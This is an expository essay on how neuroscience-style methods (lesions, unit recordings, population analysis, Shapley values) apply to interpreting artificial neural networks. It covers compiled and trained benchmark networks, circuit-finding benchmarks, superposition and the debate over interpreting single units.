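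That reply doesn't fully answer one of Sejnowski's points, that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". The program for Donkey Kong is stored in memory outside the processor, so no lesion of the processor could have shown where the game is stored. An artificial network, like a brain, stores what it has learned in its connections, so a lesion to those connections at least damages what the researcher wants to explain.

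Jonas and Kording also suggest that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Such hypotheses about structure would have been fairly easy to test, but the data did not supply them.

### A simulated fish with known wiring

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) examines a different method on a system closer to a brain. Many neuroscientists fit models that predict neural activity and rank them by accuracy. The paper tests whether an accurate model also has the right mechanism.

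One test used an existing simulation of a larval zebrafish, which swims in a virtual dish and turns to follow moving stripes. Its neural circuit is based on what biologists know of the real fish's. Eight units receive motion signals from the eyes and respond slowly, so their activity outlasts the stimulus. These drive 24 units that combine the two eyes' signals through a specific pattern of excitation and inhibition. Four command units then control how hard the fish swims and which way it turns. The models had to predict the activity of all 36 units over 256 one-millisecond time steps, using their own earlier predictions as input.

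Lueckmann and colleagues first ran the true circuit as though it were a candidate model, but withheld the visual input. It did worse than a baseline that predicted no change. Without input, the circuit's activity decayed to rest, while in the simulated fish the stripes kept the activity going. Ranking models by their error on this task would therefore have meant rejecting the correct model.

With the visual input supplied, a language model wrote and repeatedly revised the code of candidate models in two searches, and those with the lowest errors were kept. The training data covered three combinations of motion in the two eyes, and a fourth was held out as a new kind of stimulus. One search could use any design, while the other was given a list of which of the first eight units connect to which of the next 24, but not the strength of any connection or whether it excites or inhibits.

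| | Best free model | Best model with wiring | Median of top 50, free | Median of top 50, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Error in how units affect one another | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

Activity runs from 0 to 1, so the best free model was almost perfect on familiar stimuli and off by 14% of the full range on the new one. It also had the wrong mechanism. It relied heavily on connections among the 24 units, though the fish has no such connections, instead of computing those units' activity from the eight that drive them. The best model with wiring recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths.

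The median free model, however, did far better on the new stimulus than the best-scoring one, though still much worse than the median model with wiring. It described the connections about as badly as the best-scoring model did. A researcher who saw a moderate error on new stimuli could therefore underestimate how wrong the mechanism was.

The model with wiring was also more accurate on familiar stimuli, so accuracy and correct mechanism did not conflict, but a difference of 0.00004 would hardly have persuaded anyone to reject the free model. The second search also had more help than a wiring diagram alone provides. Its instructions specified which groups of units depend on their own past, which visual signal drives each of the first eight, and that swimming changes how quickly those eight respond. Every unit could also be observed without noise, which is impossible in recordings from a real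 fish.

Researchers already know the wiring of an artificial network, but it may be less useful there. Components of a transformer can pass information to nearly everything in later layers, so a list of connections rules out few mechanisms. The lesson about new stimuli applies more directly, because an account that a researcher has checked only on familiar inputs may describe a shortcut.

### Programs compiled into transformers

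A transformer with a known mechanism provides a more direct test of the methods researchers use on language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer's weights without any training.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. An *elementwise* operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A *select-aggregate* operation chooses a set of positions for each position and averages their values, as an attention head does. For example, a program can compute, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given the input "xacx", it marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

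Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with an arrow from each operation to those that use its result.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into a small feed-forward or attention block. Some feed-forward blocks are lookup tables, and others approximate a function with straight-line segments.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every block comes after those it depends on.
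5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled fraction program has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for x and one holds the fraction. One feed-forward layer computes the marks and one attention head averages them. Two further layers do nothing and are included because the architecture requires them.

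A method that can't find this mechanism has a serious problem, but finding it doesn't show much, because a compiled network is far tidier than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program kept its performance with six dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. The original had marked each number's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed version apparently encoded the destination in the size of a single value.

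The compression had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. This happened even though training could adjust only the projection and penalized any difference between a layer's output and the original output. Lindner and colleagues regard evaluations on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for a method rather than a full validation.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

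In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow a given program, so that their workings were known but their weights were more realistic than Tracr's. They started with a Tracr network and a randomly initialised transformer, and assigned each working component of the Tracr network to a component of the transformer. They then trained the transformer using activation patching. They ran the Tracr network on one input, but gave one of its components the value it takes on another input, and made the same swap in the assigned component of the transformer. Training adjusted the transformer's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs.

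This alone doesn't guarantee the intended circuit, because components outside the assignment can also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore patched those components too, and penalised any change in the output. A third part of the loss rewarded correct answers when nothing was patched. They trained their 16 main networks until both patching checks succeeded on every validation example.

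The collection has 86 networks. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs for tasks such as counting letters or removing duplicates. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for *indirect object identification*, a well-studied language task. In this task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

These networks resemble ordinary trained networks much more than Tracr's do. On the fraction task, their distribution of weights is close to that of a normally trained network, while Tracr's is far from it. When researchers removed the parts that a circuit search had rejected, these networks' accuracy also correlated more strongly with that of normal networks (0.80 across five tasks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's).

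Even in these networks, which components appear to matter depends on the kind of lesion. Gupta and colleagues found that patching components outside the known circuit, or replacing them one at a time with their averages, had almost no effect. But in one network, setting a typical outside component to zero changed 75% of the answers. When they replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 tasks with categories as answers, and was 0% and 53% on the two with numerical answers. They suggest that such drastic lesions push the network into states it never normally enters, but concede that the results of the zero lesions may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". A method's results could therefore differ from the known circuit for a legitimate reason.

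They tested five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. Each method scores the network's connections and is judged by the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC, the program that removes connections one by one, did best overall. It clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep, although the two had seemed about equally good in earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand.

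The gradient-based methods had mixed results. *Attribution patching* uses calculus to estimate the effect of patching every connection, instead of patching each in turn. The basic version did badly, but a refined version, which combines estimates taken at several points between the two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the checks were perfect. If so, basic attribution patching did badly partly because of how they built the networks.

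### Scoring methods on trained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compares methods on four trained language models, with one built network for reference. The trained models have no answer key. The benchmark instead measures how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's preference for the right answer:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

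Here $m$ is the size of that preference, $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else patched, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything patched. A circuit that matches the model exactly has $f = 1$. Because the result depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, Mueller and colleagues measure the distance from 1 at many sizes and average it:

$$\text{mismatch} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

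where $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit. The built network contains a known circuit for indirect object identification, so there they could also check the connections themselves. All the figures below are for that task.

| Method | Built network: true connections found (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small: mismatch (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5: mismatch (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
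| Patching every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Basic attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Basic attribution patching, with averages substituted | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Refined attribution patching (intermediate activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Comparing outputs with inputs, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

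Patching every connection in turn had the best score on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random on the built network, even though it measures exactly what attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. The double exclusive-or network shows the second problem, where removing $h_3$ or $h_4$ alone changes no answer when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are intact, even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ together can do the whole task.

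The benchmark's other half tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. For two-digit addition, the proposed variable is whether a 1 is carried to the tens column. If a researcher takes a model that is adding 17 and 25 and replaces this variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. The best method, which learns directions in the activations that make such swaps work, got the predicted result at most 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 and did no better than chance in Gemma-2. For multiple-choice questions about colours, the same method found a variable for the position of the correct choice, with success rates of 91% to 100% at the best layer of each of three models.

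The failure on addition is hard to interpret because the models may store the carry in a form that the methods can't detect, or they may add without carrying. Lindsay's proposal faces the same ambiguity. Researchers could test a method on two networks, one built to carry and one built to add some other way, to see whether it detects the carry only in the first.

Mueller and colleagues also tested *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features were no better for finding variables than the plain numbers in the activations. For the position variable in Gemma-2, using the plain numbers gave 84% at the best layer, while using the features gave 65%.

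A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another re-estimated each connection's effect on resampled data and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This second approach had the lowest mismatch on several tasks, but its mismatch on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for basic attribution patching. A third team traced whole paths from input to output, which worked well for indirect object identification in GPT-2 (a mismatch of 0.02) and poorly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

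None of the eight has a score on the built network. The competition therefore showed that researchers can find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour more closely, but it did not show whether those circuits contain more of the true connections.

### Whether success on built networks carries over

Gupta and colleagues call their collection a "worst-case analysis" because they argue that a method that can't recover the circuit in a tiny network with a single task won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it assumes that a built network is easier to analyze in every respect. The tiny gradients are a counterexample, since they may make a method perform worse for a reason that is absent from ordinary networks.

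The benchmark figures give little support to the opposite inference, that a method which succeeds on a built network will do well on a trained one. Basic attribution patching and the method that never intervenes scored almost the same on the built network, at 0.73 and 0.71, but their mismatches on GPT-2 were 0.03 and 0.42 respectively. This comparison involves only one built network, and a low mismatch on GPT-2 doesn't prove that a method found the true connections there. Still, the scores on the built network would have given a researcher almost no basis for choosing between these two methods.

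Circuits also seem to be less distinct from the rest of the network in trained networks than in the built ones. Gupta and colleagues patched individual components of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, and compared those inside the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand with those outside it. Patching a component inside the circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These figures leave out the first feed-forward layer, which the earlier researchers hadn't studied and which changed nearly every answer when patched. In most of the 16 built networks, by contrast, patching any component of the circuit changed every answer, and patching anything else changed almost none.

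Gupta and colleagues think that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or contain more redundancy. Their training procedure removes this feature because it penalises any component outside the intended circuit that affects the output. For the networks they added later, they patched several of these outside components at once during training to stop some from acting as backups for others. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also means that a method can pass the test without having to handle backup components.

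## What recordings of units and populations show

Gupta and colleagues knew which components of their networks mattered because they had put the circuit there through training. With an ordinary trained network, researchers usually start by recording the activity of units, looking first for the inputs that make each unit respond most.

### Finding a unit's preferred stimulus

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and look at the top of the list. A tuning curve is more systematic but covers only the property the researcher chose to vary, and it can mislead, as the brightness tuning of transistors in the MOS 6502 did. The researcher can also adjust an input until the unit responds as strongly as possible, a method Olah describes called feature visualisation.

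A ranking can only contain what was in the collection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, cites earlier work in which the explanation of a unit changed with the dataset.

Conclusions about a unit also depend on whether one examines its weaker activations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language-model unit that responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. An automated tool also attributed unrelated functions to the unit, but often the unit was responding where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

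A correct description of a unit should help someone find a stimulus that excites it more strongly than those already known. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on units of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in words. New text written from these descriptions excited the units more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

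### Concept cells and the units in CLIP

In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the inner temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these *concept cells*, because each responds to a particular person across stimuli that share no particular visual pattern.

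In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether photographed in costume or drawn.

The resemblance shows that a unit can respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing without anything peculiar to brains, since learning which captions go with which images is enough. Brains may still develop such cells differently. CLIP's training directly rewards it for treating a picture of a spider and the word "spider" alike. The patients' cells are in a region that people need to form new memories, which CLIP doesn't do after training.

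The resemblance also does not show that a cell or unit stands for exactly one thing. A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures in a session, so a cell that responded to one actress might also respond to someone who was not pictured. Researchers can run millions of images through CLIP, but they still have to decide whether spiders and Spider-Man are one concept or two. In both cases, researchers picked the famous examples from a great many recordings because they were so clear.

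### The dispute over selective units

In 2018 a group at DeepMind tested whether such clear units matter more to a network than the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on test images. (In convolutional networks they treated all the copies of a unit across the image as one.)

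In a small multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs from ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing a selective unit did no more harm than removing an unselective one.

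In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, written for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) reported that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The technical paper suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes, and networks trained with it also withstood the loss of units better.

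*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the damage. Removing a single unit often barely changed a network's accuracy across all classes but substantially harmed its accuracy on particular ones. Averaging can hide such harm when there are many classes. If removing a unit made a network fail on only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. With ten kinds of digit, the same failure could lower accuracy by ten points, so averaging explains less of the result there. But the digit network had two hidden layers of 128 units each and could easily have had several detectors for every digit, in which case removing one might do little harm.

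These findings are compatible. Morcos and colleagues showed that a high selectivity score does not identify the units a network most depends on overall, and Zhou and colleagues showed that a unit can still matter a good deal to one class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that because their index measures selectivity for whole classes, a unit that responds only to fur would get a low score if many of the classes are furry animals. A unit that carries a little information about every class also scores low, though they got similar results with a measure that counts such information.

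Two years later the argument had moved from the units to how researchers present them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt object that a striking picture produces a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network accurately. Researchers who show the images that most excite a unit usually assume that the unit is typical and that it is responsible for some definite part of what the network does. Both assumptions can be tested, but often aren't. Morcos and Leavitt want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that experiments could disprove.

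*Saliency maps*, heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, can look sensible even when they don't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many methods for making these maps gave almost the same map after they replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps were often close to the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked sensible because edges look important to people.

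*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a well-known 2009 brain-imaging experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon that appeared to respond, because it tested so many locations without correcting for chance. The equivalent control for a recording from a trained network is to run the same analysis on an untrained one.

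### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Many units have no single preferred stimulus. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit.

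A small case shows how this can work. Suppose two units have to represent three features, and each feature, when present, produces one of these pairs of activations:

$$a = (1,\; 0), \quad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\; -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later unit can detect feature $a$ by multiplying the two activations by $a$'s two numbers, adding the products, and turning negative totals into zero. The products add up to 1 when $a$ is present and −½ when $b$ or $c$ is, so the unit responds only to $a$. Similar units can detect $b$ and $c$. Two units can therefore represent three features without errors, provided only one feature occurs at a time. When $a$ and $b$ occur together, the units that detect them each respond at half strength. The arrangement suits features that rarely occur together, like cat faces and car fronts.

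A recording of the first of the two units would show its activity rising for $a$ and falling for $b$ and $c$. The second unit does not respond to $a$ and responds in opposite directions to $b$ and $c$. Neither unit stands for $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone, although the pair works perfectly.

The sparse autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested are an attempt to recover the directions. Each is a second network, trained on the recorded activations $x$ of the first:

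$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \quad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d, \quad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. The first part of the loss penalises differences between the original activations and their reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second part penalises the total activity in $f$, which pushes most of its entries to zero on any given input. In the small case, $f$ would ideally have three entries, one for each feature, and the columns of $W_d$ would be $a$, $b$ and $c$. In a real model nobody knows how many features there are, so the researcher must choose the length of $f$ and the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty.

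The reconstruction is also incomplete. In a forum comment, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the best available reconstruction made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, agreed with the general point but replied that it is difficult to convert a loss into an equivalent amount of computing power.

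Méloux and colleagues also list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reflect only the input text, not anything the model learned to do with it. These features also did poorly in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which further weakens the case for studying them instead of the units themselves. Anthropic's interpretability team did much to popularise the method. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has moved towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

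### The return to single units

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a language model's feed-forward units are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of a sparse autoencoder. If so, researchers don't get a sparser set by training an autoencoder.

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was largely a misreading. Cammarata and Olah had found the original example, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog units. They thought the dog units stored the car feature for later units to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination. Cammarata also attributes the hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100%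 of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata counts each unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this view, many units that look like mixtures have expanded what they detect in small steps. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

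The 90% figure is loose because it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the essay includes a number because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

Tigges and colleagues took measurements that leave less room for judgement. In the model they studied, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a unit's description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly lenient, since a unit that responds to Colorado will seldom activate in random text. A harder test was to predict the unit's activation token by token. Replacing the real values with the predicted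 ones at strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined how a unit affects the output as well as what activates it. A feed-forward unit multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have no obvious connection, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to say "John". An automated description of when the unit activates does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

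The "John" unit is a serious problem for the method of interpreting units by their preferred stimuli. The inputs that excite it make it look polysemantic, but its output has one clear meaning, which a researcher would find only by reading its outgoing weights or by intervening. Part of the older evidence that units are uninterpretable may therefore come from looking only at the inputs that excite them. Even so, in the second post, units chosen partly by their outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

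*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published at the end of November 2026 as a reply to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues, measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that most units have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it raises Lillicrap and Kording's worry again, because an account that mentions 286,000 units for every token is too long to reason with, even if each unit is clear.

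The reply also raises a doubt about how selective expert units are. In two other models of the same type, the units looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead, the units looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped.

### An easy feature and a hard one

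A researcher can avoid having to decide what each unit means by analysing a whole layer as a population. But population methods generally look for the strongest patterns in the activity, and the network's behaviour may depend more on weaker ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem with an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

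They trained a four-layer perceptron on lists of 32 binary inputs to give two answers at once:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy answer copies one input. The hard answer is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are on, which extends exclusive-or from two inputs to four. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The network learned the easy answer almost at once and the hard one more slowly, but by the end of training it gave both perfectly on new examples.

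Lampinen and colleagues then recorded the last layer before the outputs and measured how much of its activity each feature explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance left after predicting the activations from the feature}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network reads both out from that layer in the same way, using a single set of weights for each.

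A common next step is *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most, so that a researcher can plot it in two dimensions. Here the plot shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the hard feature's values mixed together inside both. A researcher would reasonably conclude that the network computes $A$ and little else, and would miss the hard feature, which is half of what the network computes.

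For a feature that is on half the time, the variance it explains is $d^2/4$, where $d$ is the distance between the average activity with the feature on and with it off. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the easy feature's two clusters are about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as far apart as the hard feature's. This fits what Lampinen and colleagues found when they pushed the activity along these directions. They could flip either answer without changing the other, and the hard answer needed a much smaller push, so the network was fully using the hard feature despite its smaller variance.

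Looking at single units doesn't help, because most units in the layer responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually had more of their activity explained by the easy one. Labelling each unit by the feature that drives it most would therefore miss the hard feature. Similarity scores have the same weakness, because they rate a network that computes both features as very similar to one that computes only the easy one.

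Anyone who knows to look for the hard feature can still find it in the recording. A researcher who suspected that the network was adding up four of its inputs could try all 35,960 sets of four. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate features for a language model. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and overlooks others that matter as much.

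The bias toward easy features has no simple correction. Part of it comes from learning order, and training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a complicated feature can be computed in more ways, which spreads its signal over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap closed, but the second step required knowing which four inputs to use. Features that were rare in the training data also had weaker signals than common ones. Some image networks showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although shape was harder to learn. Without knowing a network's training history, a researcher can't tell how far a weak signal understates a feature's importance.

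### What recording alone can support

If a simple readout recovers a feature from a layer on new inputs, the information is available there, but training may not have put it there. In the last experiment, a linear readout recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network, whose random weights had passed the input along. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with an untrained one before concluding that it learned to represent a feature. Even if it did, the rest of the network may not use that feature.

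Complete recordings of an artificial network can sometimes prove that information is absent. In a multilayer perceptron, everything that reaches the output passes through each layer, so if two inputs produce identical activations in one layer, they also produce identical outputs, whatever the later weights are. Recordings from a brain can almost never prove this, because some unrecorded cell might carry the difference.

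A failed readout is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers. Every step produces another encrypted number, and only someone with the key can read the result. A recording of such a system would contain everything it computed but look like noise. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and there is little reason to think that trained networks work this way, but the example shows that a feature can determine the answer without being visible in any plot.

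## What lesions show

If removing a part disrupts a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part, which a recording alone can't show. The part doesn't necessarily perform the behaviour, and a part whose removal does no harm may still play a role in it. Researchers often conclude otherwise in both cases, and they can be wrong even about a system with three parts.

### A system with a spare part

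Suppose a system scores 100 if part C and at least one of parts A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. Removing only A or only B leaves the score at 100, because the other is still there. Removing C drops it to 0. Someone who lesioned the parts one at a time would report that C does everything and that A and B do nothing, although removing A and B together also drops the score to 0. The result for C is ambiguous too, since C might do the hard part of the task or might only be the power supply.

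Lesioning several parts at once reveals the dependence on A and B, but it produces a great many scores. Researchers often summarise them with the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Imagine assembling the system from nothing, one part at a time, and crediting each part with the change in the score when it goes in. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, write it as

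$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one order of adding them, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts already in place when part $i$ arrives, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are intact.

| Order of adding the parts | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
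| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

A and B now get some credit because each matters in one situation, when C is present and the other is missing.

The three values still don't describe how the parts work together. A system in which A, B and C independently added 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7 points would have the same values but no spare part. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) distinguish these systems with a further measure in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. It is the value of two parts treated as one, minus the value of each part when the other is missing. For A and B this gives 50 − 50 − 50 = −50, and the negative result means they can stand in for each other. In the independent system it gives 0.

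A part can also have a high Shapley value when it only corrects another part's output. In the four-unit network for exclusive-or, if an arrangement of units counts as a success only when it gets every input right, $h_2$ has a value of one half and the other three units have one sixth each, even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ can do the whole task without $h_2$. All of $h_2$'s credit comes from arrangements that include $h_1$, whose count it cancels when both inputs are on.

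### The network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag found a similar clean-up arrangement in a network that nobody had wired by hand. An evolutionary program produced both its wiring and its weights by repeatedly varying the best players of each generation. The network plays Space Invaders and has 19 units. Twelve receive a compressed version of two frames of the game, six represent the available actions, and one lies in between. It plays poorly, with a mean score of 337 against about 1,650 for a person, but it does better than random play (148) and the same network when it receives noise instead of the game (175).

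Removing the units one at a time showed that two of the input units mattered most and that losing unit 0 had almost no effect. Cutting the 51 connections one at a time then showed that the most damaging cut was to the connection from unit 0 back to itself. So the network played normally without unit 0 and all 11 of its connections, but played badly when only the connection from unit 0 to itself was cut.

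Recordings of the units showed why. Unit 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input that Fakhar and Hilgetag label −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, unit 0 becomes so active that it overrides the other actions, and the player stands still. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from −4, unit 0 stays quiet and the score recovers. Removing the whole unit does no harm because it removes both connections.

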